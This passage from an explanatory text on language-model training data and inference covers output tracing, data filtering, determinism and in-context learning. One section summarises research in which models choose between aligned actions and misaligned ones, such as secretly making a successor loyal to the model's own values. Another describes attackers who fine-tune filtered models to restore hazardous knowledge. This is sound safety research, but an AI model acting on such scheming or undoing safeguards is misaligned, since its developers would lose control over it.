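How much a model retains of the average text is a weak guide to how much it retains of any particular one, though. Three gigabytes can hold about 5,000 novels, so a model could memorise a great deal of text verbatim while retaining almost nothing specific about the typical web page. It would probably memorise mainly text that the corpus repeats. The experiments on web text excluded repetition by design, whereas Dolma 3 deliberately repeats its highest-scoring pages.

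### Tracing an output to documents

If a model produces a surprising sentence, one can search the corpus for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents the Allen Institute's tool for this, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how it works. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a search can halve the remaining range at each step, so about 43 comparisons are enough for trillions of tokens. For each word in the model's output, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

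In one example, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and the tool finds "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and several other fragments word for word in the training text. A long and unusual match probably means the model memorised the passage, but a short one may be a phrase that thousands of people have written independently. Even an exact match doesn't show that the document containing it caused the output.

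The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. A competing method scored 30 to 45 percentage points higher on these longer snippets.

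Influence functions don't depend on matching words. They estimate how the loss on a given answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. A common form is

influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a) · H⁻¹ g(d)

where g(d) and g(a) are the lists of slopes of the loss on the document and on the answer, and H describes how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move. If the two lists point in the same direction, an update that lowers the loss on the document also lowers it on the answer. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

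*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models draw on documents that show how to carry out a procedure when they reason. For example, a worked solution to one equation can help a model solve another with different numbers. If this is right, searching the corpus for the answer itself would often miss the relevant documents.

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech studied the influence of kinds of text, rather than single documents, on Olmo 3. According to *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, by the Allen Institute (Ai2), they sampled 5.68 million documents from 576 categories and estimated each category's influence on four sets of test questions. Questions about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations depended unusually heavily on literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer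 threads. Questions about social science depended on much the same expository writing as questions about natural science.

Matlin and Chakraborty also checked their estimates by making a trained model "unlearn" the literature documents that had scored as most influential. The model's results on the social questions fell further than when it unlearned random literature documents. This is better evidence than the estimates alone, but unlearning alters finished parameters, and a model that had never trained on those documents might have learned the same ability from others.

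### Removing a subject from the corpus

To test directly what part of the corpus does, researchers can change it and train a new model from the start. Few groups can do this often because each run takes so much computing. In the two projects described below, training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and treated any document in the corpus with at least two of these terms as suspect. The strict filter dropped all suspect documents, 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but for the final 50 billion tokens it passed suspect documents to a classifier and dropped only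 those the classifier confirmed, about 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, so they set aside every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which they hid the options and compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge outside biology.

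The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject. The models remained resistant to relearning it for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times as long as models that relied on existing post-training safeguards. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid one of those safeguards but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. These results fit the explanation that post-training often hides knowledge that the parameters still contain, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

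Filtering did not stop the models from using the same knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the context. A post-training method that scrambles the model's internal vectors on such text prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

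The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms, introducing errors, and added the results to the last stage of training. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology helped the models guess.

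It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. The unfiltered model got only about half of the original questions right, so there was limited knowledge to remove. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology text left in the corpus.

Filters seem to work less well on tendencies than on facts. Two other groups had removed toxic and other harmful text, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a technical fact because it is precise and comes from a few documents, whereas writing an insult takes no special knowledge and a model can put one together from almost any text. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Filtering by subject also can't catch traits that models pass on through apparently unrelated data.

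### Adding text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied models' tendencies, using the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as its baseline. Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. The paper examined whether such text makes a model more likely to choose that kind of action when the context describes it as an AI assistant.

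It wrote 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning contrary to what the developers intend. About two thirds of the questions draw on articles and podcasts, and the rest on textbooks.

The team trained three more versions of the model. For one, it removed most text about AI. For the other two, it kept that text and added artificial documents, such as news reports and film plots. AI systems make the misaligned choice in the documents added for one version and the aligned choice in those added for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

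| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

The added documents were based on the article questions, with almost 3,000 for each question and each direction, so a low rate on those questions could partly reflect answers learned from those documents. No documents were based on the textbook questions, which makes the fall from 40 to 6 per cent on them the more important result. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

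The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. The unchanged model and the one trained on misaligned examples both scored close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between two options, so neither showed much preference. The misaligned examples also had no effect on the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues then put all four versions through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with aligned examples made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, against 34 per cent for the unchanged version. The version with misaligned examples also did better than the unchanged one. The team tentatively suggests that it is easier to train a bad behaviour out of a model that has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. If they are right, developers can't judge a document's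 effect on the finished model simply by whether they approve of the behaviour in it.

Each version was trained only once, and the post-training data dealt mostly with misuse by users, not with deception or power-seeking by the model. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting over many steps with real tools, which models of this size can't do well enough to test. The aligned examples lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not need to be in the corpus from the start. When the team added them only in the last 1 per cent of the training before post-training, the final model made the misaligned choice 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they were included throughout.

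## The trained model as a fixed computation

When training ends, the developer copies the chosen checkpoint to the machines that will run it. Ordinary use then reads the parameters but doesn't write to them. This is why people call a trained model fixed, and the claim has an exact form. If the parameters θ, the program code and the numerical procedure stay the same, the forward pass is a function F that assigns one set of next-token probabilities p to each context c:

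p = F(θ, c)

The numerical procedure includes how many bits the computer uses for each number and the order in which it adds numbers. If none of this changes, the same context produces the same probabilities on every run.

Hydari and Iqbal discuss several apparent exceptions. Some training recipes use dropout, which sets internal numbers to zero at random, but standard inference code switches it off. Many large models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, but they normally select the experts by a calculation on the token's vector, not at random. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps that can differ between runs. These steps are ordinary generated tokens, so the differences come from how the code chooses tokens, not from random branching in the network.

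Calling a model fixed can mean any of four things. Each row of the table requires everything in the rows above it to stay the same, plus something more.

| What someone may call fixed | What else has to stay the same | Does it hold in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | Only the stored numbers | Yes, until the developer changes them |
| The function from context to probabilities | Code and numerical procedure | Nearly, apart from small rounding differences |
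| The text produced for a request | Context, rule for choosing tokens, random numbers | Often not |
| The behaviour of the service | Instructions, tools, documents, routing | No |

To keep the parameters the same, developers copy the file that stores them rather than repeat the training. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that even if a developer published all its code, data and settings, someone who repeated the training might not get identical parameters. The result also depends on the chips, the software versions and how the work is scheduled across machines.

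### Temperature, sampling and seeds

The generation loop usually chooses each token by a weighted random draw. The temperature T controls how even the weights are. It divides every score before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer support system with four possible next steps, which they treat as single tokens. The scores stay at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and only the temperature changes.

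| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for details | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so the code usually picks the highest-scoring token instead. This is called greedy decoding.

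To draw a token at a temperature of 1, the code divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four pieces with the lengths in the column for that temperature. It then generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose piece contains it. The piece for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637, and the piece for escalating the case runs from 0.637 to 0.839, so 0.7 selects escalation.

These numbers normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a sampled text is repeatable in principle. Suppose two copies of a model start with the same context, code and seed. If they compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, they choose the same token. Each copy appends that token to its context, so the contexts still match, and both generators have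 advanced by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to every later token.

Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with a script. It loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed. Each copy then draws 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, and the script checks that the two sequences match. Some commercial services also accept a seed, but may promise only to try to repeat the output. The argument holds only if identical contexts give exactly the same probabilities, and on a busy server they often don't.

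### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

Hosted services often give different replies to identical requests even with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. The differences come from rounding.

Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

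The routines in a typical forward pass add numbers in a set order, but that order can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch there are enough sums to keep every core of the graphics chip busy, so each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the routine may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the common explanation, that the order depends on which of the chip's parallel cores finishes first, is wrong for a language model's forward pass. It multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results.

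The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The content of their requests doesn't affect the answer, but the number of requests can change how numbers are rounded during the computation. The server is deterministic in the sense that it would produce the same output if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches again, but an individual user can't control the other requests.

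Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities vary. They ran exam questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of chip, and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90 per cent of those tokens' probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The larger shifts were mostly in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

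The softmax explains this pattern. The scores shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but the slope of a token's probability with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If a score shifts by 0.01, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.0025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by about 0.0001.

A small shift in the probabilities can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". Rounding differences could make "butter" more likely than "eggs", and the model would then generate every later token from a different context.

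Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

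The company then switched to routines whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for its explanation, because the switch removed the variation without changing the parameters or the prompt. The figure of 80 is less informative, since it comes from one prompt and one model. A shorter answer, or one with fewer near-ties, would probably vary less.

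In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of requests. They ran 350 requests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first one at a time and then while other requests were arriving. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, usually almost no tokens matched at the same position, although the two outputs could still have much the same meaning.

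### What repeatable text costs

The batch-independent routines are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller Qwen model producing 1,000 short replies. It took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-independent routines, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach.

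In tests by Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. The slowdown could be greater even when only one request needed repeatable text. With 11 requests in normal mode, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable text, all of them had to use the slower routines and the rate fell to 415.

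LLM-42, the method Gond and colleagues propose, avoids this by generating first and checking afterwards. The server produces a few dozen tokens with the fast routines, then runs them through the model again in a pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. It sends matching tokens to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and continues from there. Checking takes little time because the model can process existing tokens in parallel. In the test with 11 requests, the method produced 911 tokens per second. Longer stretches between checks lead to more discarded work, about 7 per cent with 32 tokens and 46 per cent with 256, so the method checks short stretches of several requests together.

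Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-independent routines cut throughput by up to 74 per cent. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. These figures all come from teams proposing an alternative, who have a reason to test the older method where it does badly. Still, the teams agree that repeatable text is possible but slower to generate.

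Reproducibility also depends on how the server handles each prompt. *Vosti* (2026) notes that a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. If it does this differently on a second run, the routines receive different inputs, and even perfectly consistent routines can't correct for that. *BlockLock* (2026) says current serving systems don't provide reproducibility in practice, and proposes fixing the batch size.

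Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default, because a single repeatable answer hides what else a model might do. A dangerous reply that appears once in a thousand draws may never show up in a test that uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This is a good argument against testing only with greedy decoding, but a weaker one against consistent arithmetic. A tester can use batch-independent routines and still sample a thousand replies with a thousand seeds. The replies would differ, and the tester could reproduce a dangerous one by reusing its seed.

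### What can change around the parameters

A hosted model is part of a larger system, and several other parts can change its behaviour:

- The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, are part of the context.
- Retrieved documents and saved notes about a user also enter the context, and the documents may have changed since the last request.
- Tools such as web search or a customer database can return different results for the same query.
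- Routing software decides which server, and sometimes which model, receives a request.
- Servers may store or calculate numbers at different precisions.

In the function p = F(θ, c), the first three change the context c, and a change of precision changes the calculation. Routing can change the context or the calculation, or substitute a model with different parameters θ.

Anthropic had several such problems with its Claude models in August and September 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company attributes users' complaints about worse answers to infrastructure faults alone and says that it never lowers model quality because of demand.

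One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some short requests to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to load balancing raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't say whether those servers used the same parameters as the others, so this fault may not be a pure case of a fixed model behaving differently.

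Another fault clearly arose in the calculation. From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic restored the previous setting on 2 September.

The third fault was in the code that selects tokens. Claude computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, carried out some steps with 32 bits. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded from selection. Anthropic had worked around this since December 2024. In late August 2025 it installed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate error in a fast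 method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The error could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Testing the checkpoint before release would also have missed these faults, because they weren't in the checkpoint.

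In spring 2026, changes to Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had a similar effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" in March and restored it in April after users complained. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the company's account of another error, which kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions and made the model seem forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction made the model's code worse, and the company removed it four days later.

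A provider may instead replace the checkpoint and keep the name. Joshi and colleagues warn that cloud companies can do this without telling users. Users might see the same symptoms as in Anthropic's cases, but the cause is different. Repairing a server fault restores the original function. A new checkpoint is a different function, and the provider can restore the old one only by reloading the old file. Someone who has downloaded a model can check that the file is unchanged, but users of a hosted service depend on what the provider discloses. OpenAI, for example, has attached a code called a system fingerprint to its responses to help users track such changes.

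### Two copies in two conversations

Two copies of one checkpoint are the same model, even if they answer the same question differently because their conversations differ. Suppose a company runs two copies, one helping a user plan a dinner for someone with a nut allergy and the other discussing a poem. When asked to suggest a dessert, the first avoids almonds and the second recommends an almond cake.

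The two copies still have the same parameters and compute the same function; only their contexts differ. If the company moved the full text of the dinner conversation, with its instructions, to the second copy, that copy would respond as the first does and avoid almonds too, apart from differences due to rounding and random draws. If the company deleted the text, neither copy would retain anything about the allergy. Servers do keep intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens at every step. But the parameters and the text are enough to recompute this cache.

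One copy can also serve both users at once, in the same batch. The difference between their conversations is therefore in the context, which is also why a model can pick up a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to its parameters.

### A fixed rule with unforeseen results

Even if a company removed all the variation described so far, nobody could tell what the model would write just by reading its parameters. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, shows how a fully known rule can have unforeseen results. It uses a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The rule is simple and involves no chance.

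Yet one starting pattern of five cells takes 1,103 steps to settle. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears every four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell. Conway didn't know whether any finite pattern could grow forever, and offered a $50 prize for an answer. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won it by finding a pattern that produces a new glider every 30 steps, which the rule had allowed from the start.

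People can predict some outcomes in the Game of Life without running it. Anyone who knows how gliders move can work out where a lone one will be after 4,000 steps. But mathematicians have proved that no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

Language models are unpredictable for a more practical reason. A forward pass ends after a known amount of arithmetic, so a developer can always find the probabilities for a given context by running the model. But there are far too many contexts to run, and no known method derives the probabilities for all of them from the parameters. Developers can still estimate a great deal by testing a sample, and because the parameters are fixed, the results remain informative after release. These results are less reliable for contexts unlike any in the sample, even when the parameters and the arithmetic stay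 the same.

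## Learning from the context while the parameters stay fixed

In 2020, OpenAI tested its language model GPT-3 on various tasks by putting a few worked examples into the context. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reproduces a prompt for translation. The prompt starts with the instruction "Translate English to French", lists pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée", and ends with "cheese =>", so that the French word comes next. OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 further for the task, and processing the examples didn't change its parameters.

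*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples in its context, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. Researchers use the term in-context learning when examples or information in the context improve a model's performance on a task while its parameters stay unchanged.

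The function p = F(θ, c) allows for this, since the examples are part of the context c. But it is still the hard case for the claim that a model is fixed after training, because people normally say someone has learned when they get better at a task after seeing examples. The TriviaQA result is a reason for some caution about calling this learning. An answered question about rivers rarely contains the answer to one about opera, so the examples can't have supplied many of the facts GPT-3 needed. They probably made it clearer what sort of answer should follow. *The Prompt Report* points out that GPT-3's developers said in-context learning need not involve learning a new task.

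Models from 2025 and 2026 can take in much longer contexts, but they don't always apply what is in them. Petty et al. (2026) gave models a grammar (a set of rules for building strings of symbols) and asked them whether a given string followed it. Even the most advanced reasoning models they tested did poorly. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, cite a benchmark of bank customer service. The best models solved about 25 per cent of the tasks when they had to search for the bank's rules, and only about 40 per cent when the relevant documents were already in the context.

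### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one mechanism behind in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that raises the probability of whatever followed the current token when it last occurred. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, and the two work together as follows:

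1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the vector at the last position, which is the second "cat". This query matches the key of any position that "cat" came before.
3. The position of "sat" matches, so its value vector gets most of the weight in the average.
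4. The result raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

Once the generation loop appends "sat", the same steps favour "on", and the model can repeat the whole sentence this way. A single attention layer can't do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the vectors at "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information, so there is nothing to match until the earlier head has run.

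The parameters store the copying procedure, and the context supplies the tokens to copy. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models could hardly have memorised. Developers did not specify these heads, but text is often repetitive, so a head that exploits repetition lowers the loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes in-context learning in general as an ability that develops implicitly during next-token training and can be transient.

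Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When the team changed the network design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also occurred at that time. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

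This is strong evidence for small models. For large ones, the team had mainly correlations, and it hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning. This hypothesis depends on heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head might connect "cheese =>" with the earlier lines of the translation prompt, where a French phrase follows the arrow.

Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, question how general the procedure is. They found that the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, were worse at continuing a pattern when it consisted of rarer tokens. The choice of tokens shouldn't matter if a model simply copies what came next the last time the pattern appeared. Niu et al. conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorised training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. That seems a fair description of a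 procedure that gradient descent has fitted mostly to common tokens.

### Recognising a task or working one out

One theory is that examples help the model infer which task it faces, out of many that it already met in pretraining. Bayes' rule describes the inference:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

Suppose that 1 per cent of texts with a certain opening are English–French word lists, and that a correct pair is a hundred times as likely in a word list as in the other texts. The odds that the text is a word list start at 1 to 99. One correct pair makes them roughly even, and a second raises them to about 100 to 1. This would explain why two or three examples can be enough for a model to continue the list correctly, even though they are far too few to teach anyone French.

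*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up such a task from relatively few examples without any change to its parameters. In their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than about learning it.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) review several experiments, which have mixed results. In one from 2022, replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones did little harm to performance, which makes sense if the examples mainly show what kind of task it is. Later work found that larger models do learn switched labels from the context, so identifying the task can't be all that the examples do.

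Another theory is that the forward pass carries out something like a learning algorithm. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers from scratch on inputs and outputs of linear functions. When the context contained examples of a function not in the training data, the models predicted its outputs for new inputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. They couldn't have memorized that function, although training had prepared them for functions of the same kind.

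A small example shows how attention could carry out gradient descent. The context gives outputs of 3 for the input 1 and 6 for the input 2, and the model has to predict the output for 4. Gradient descent could fit y = wx, starting at w = 0. If the loss is half the summed squared error, its slope at w = 0 is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. A step size of 0.2 therefore moves w to 3, and the prediction is 12.

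An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing w. It weights each earlier output by 0.2 times the product of its input and the new input, then adds the results. The weights are 0.2 × 1 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 2 × 4 = 1.6, so the prediction is 0.8 × 3 + 1.6 × 6 = 12. Dherin and colleagues show that, with suitable parameters, a layer of this type is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent. Unlike the usual attention layer, it has no softmax. They call the result an existence proof. It shows that a network could work this way, but not whether language models do.

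Both theories can be true, for different models or tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on increasingly varied sets of linear functions. When the sets had little variety, the models could learn a function from examples only if it resembled those in training, but with enough variety they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. Variety may also have drawbacks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that training data with more unusual cases helps a model select the right task, but hurts its performance on new tasks if training data is limited.

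For language models trained on web text, it is hard to tell which theory applies to a given result. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one seen in training. To apply this distinction, researchers need to know what was in the training text, which few developers disclose.

### A context as a change to the parameters

Dherin and colleagues also proved a result that seems to make the distinction between context and parameters less clear. In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward layer, which first multiplies it by a table of parameters, W. Let a be the attention output at some position without the context, and a + d the output with it. The multiplication then gives Wa without the context and W(a + d) with it.

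Someone could get the second result without the context by adding a suitable table M to W. It has to satisfy

(W + M)a = W(a + d), which simplifies to Ma = Wd

Many tables do. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and |a|² is its squared length. Multiplying M by a gives Wd because aᵀa equals |a|².

To check this with numbers, let W have rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and let a = (1, 2) and d = (2, 1).

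- Wd = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1, 3 × 2 + 4 × 1) = (5, 10), and |a|² = 1 + 4 = 5.
- The rows of M are 5 × (1, 2) / 5 = (1, 2) and 10 × (1, 2) / 5 = (2, 4).
- W + M has the rows (3, 3) and (5, 8). Multiplied by a, it gives (9, 21).
- With the context, a + d = (3, 3), and W(a + d) is also (9, 21).

Both rows of M are multiples of (1, 2), which means M has rank one. This is the simplest kind of nonzero change to W.

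The formula requires a to be non-zero. In real transformers, a skip connection adds the attention output back in after the feed-forward layer, so the formula must also add the vector d there. With this addition, the result holds for a stack of blocks, each with its own M and d. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) develops the theory further for deep transformers.

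The model never computes M, and W stays fixed throughout. The result shows only that a different calculation would give the same output. It also holds for any context and any parameters, including the random ones a network has before training, when examples don't help. So the formula alone can't explain why examples improve a trained model's answers.

Dherin and colleagues also describe M's token-by-token changes as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because one can write any series of additions to a table in that form. Their better evidence is an experiment. They gave a trained transformer examples in context and, separately, trained a copy on the same examples. The loss fell in similar ways, and the changes to the table pointed in similar directions. But all their experiments used linear regression, which is much simpler than language.

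M also depends on the token being processed, since each token has its own a and d. If another token's attention output without the context is (2, −1), multiplying it by the M in the example gives (0, 0), so M changes nothing for that token, although the context might. So in general, no single fixed change to W can replace a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues found a single table that approximates the effect for many tokens in a one-layer model, but adding this table to W would actually change the parameters.

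### Testing how well it generalises

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) starts from a definition used in learning theory. A learner has learned a task if, after seeing examples, it will very probably make few errors on new ones. In de Wynter's version, this must hold even when the new cases follow a different distribution from the examples. The definition sets no condition on parameters, so in-context learning can qualify as learning, and experiments have to show how well it meets the definition.

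De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the context and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used material such as strings of symbols and mazes, to minimise how much the models could rely on their knowledge of language. Eight of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. Because 5 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95 per cent.

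Accuracy generally improved with more examples, and the best averages usually came with 50 or 100, many more than one would expect from GPT-3's prompts. With that many examples, models did about as well when random words replaced the instructions, which shows that the models were extracting something from the examples themselves.

But the results varied widely between similar tasks. The best average accuracy was 94 per cent for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63 per cent for checking a path through a maze, although the same simple type of machine can solve both. It was 16 per cent for adding up a vending machine's balance, the only task without yes-or-no answers. Accuracy also tended to fall as the test cases became less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust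 one.

That conclusion seems right for the models tested, but it is a weaker argument against using the word "learning" once they are compared with conventional methods. De Wynter also trained decision trees, small neural networks and similar programs on some of the tasks. All but one of these also got worse when the test cases changed, and nobody doubts that they learn. The study left out models with built-in reasoning. De Wynter expects them to do better but remain inconsistent, and the poor results of Petty et al. are in line with that expectation.

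### Reasoning text and notes as memory

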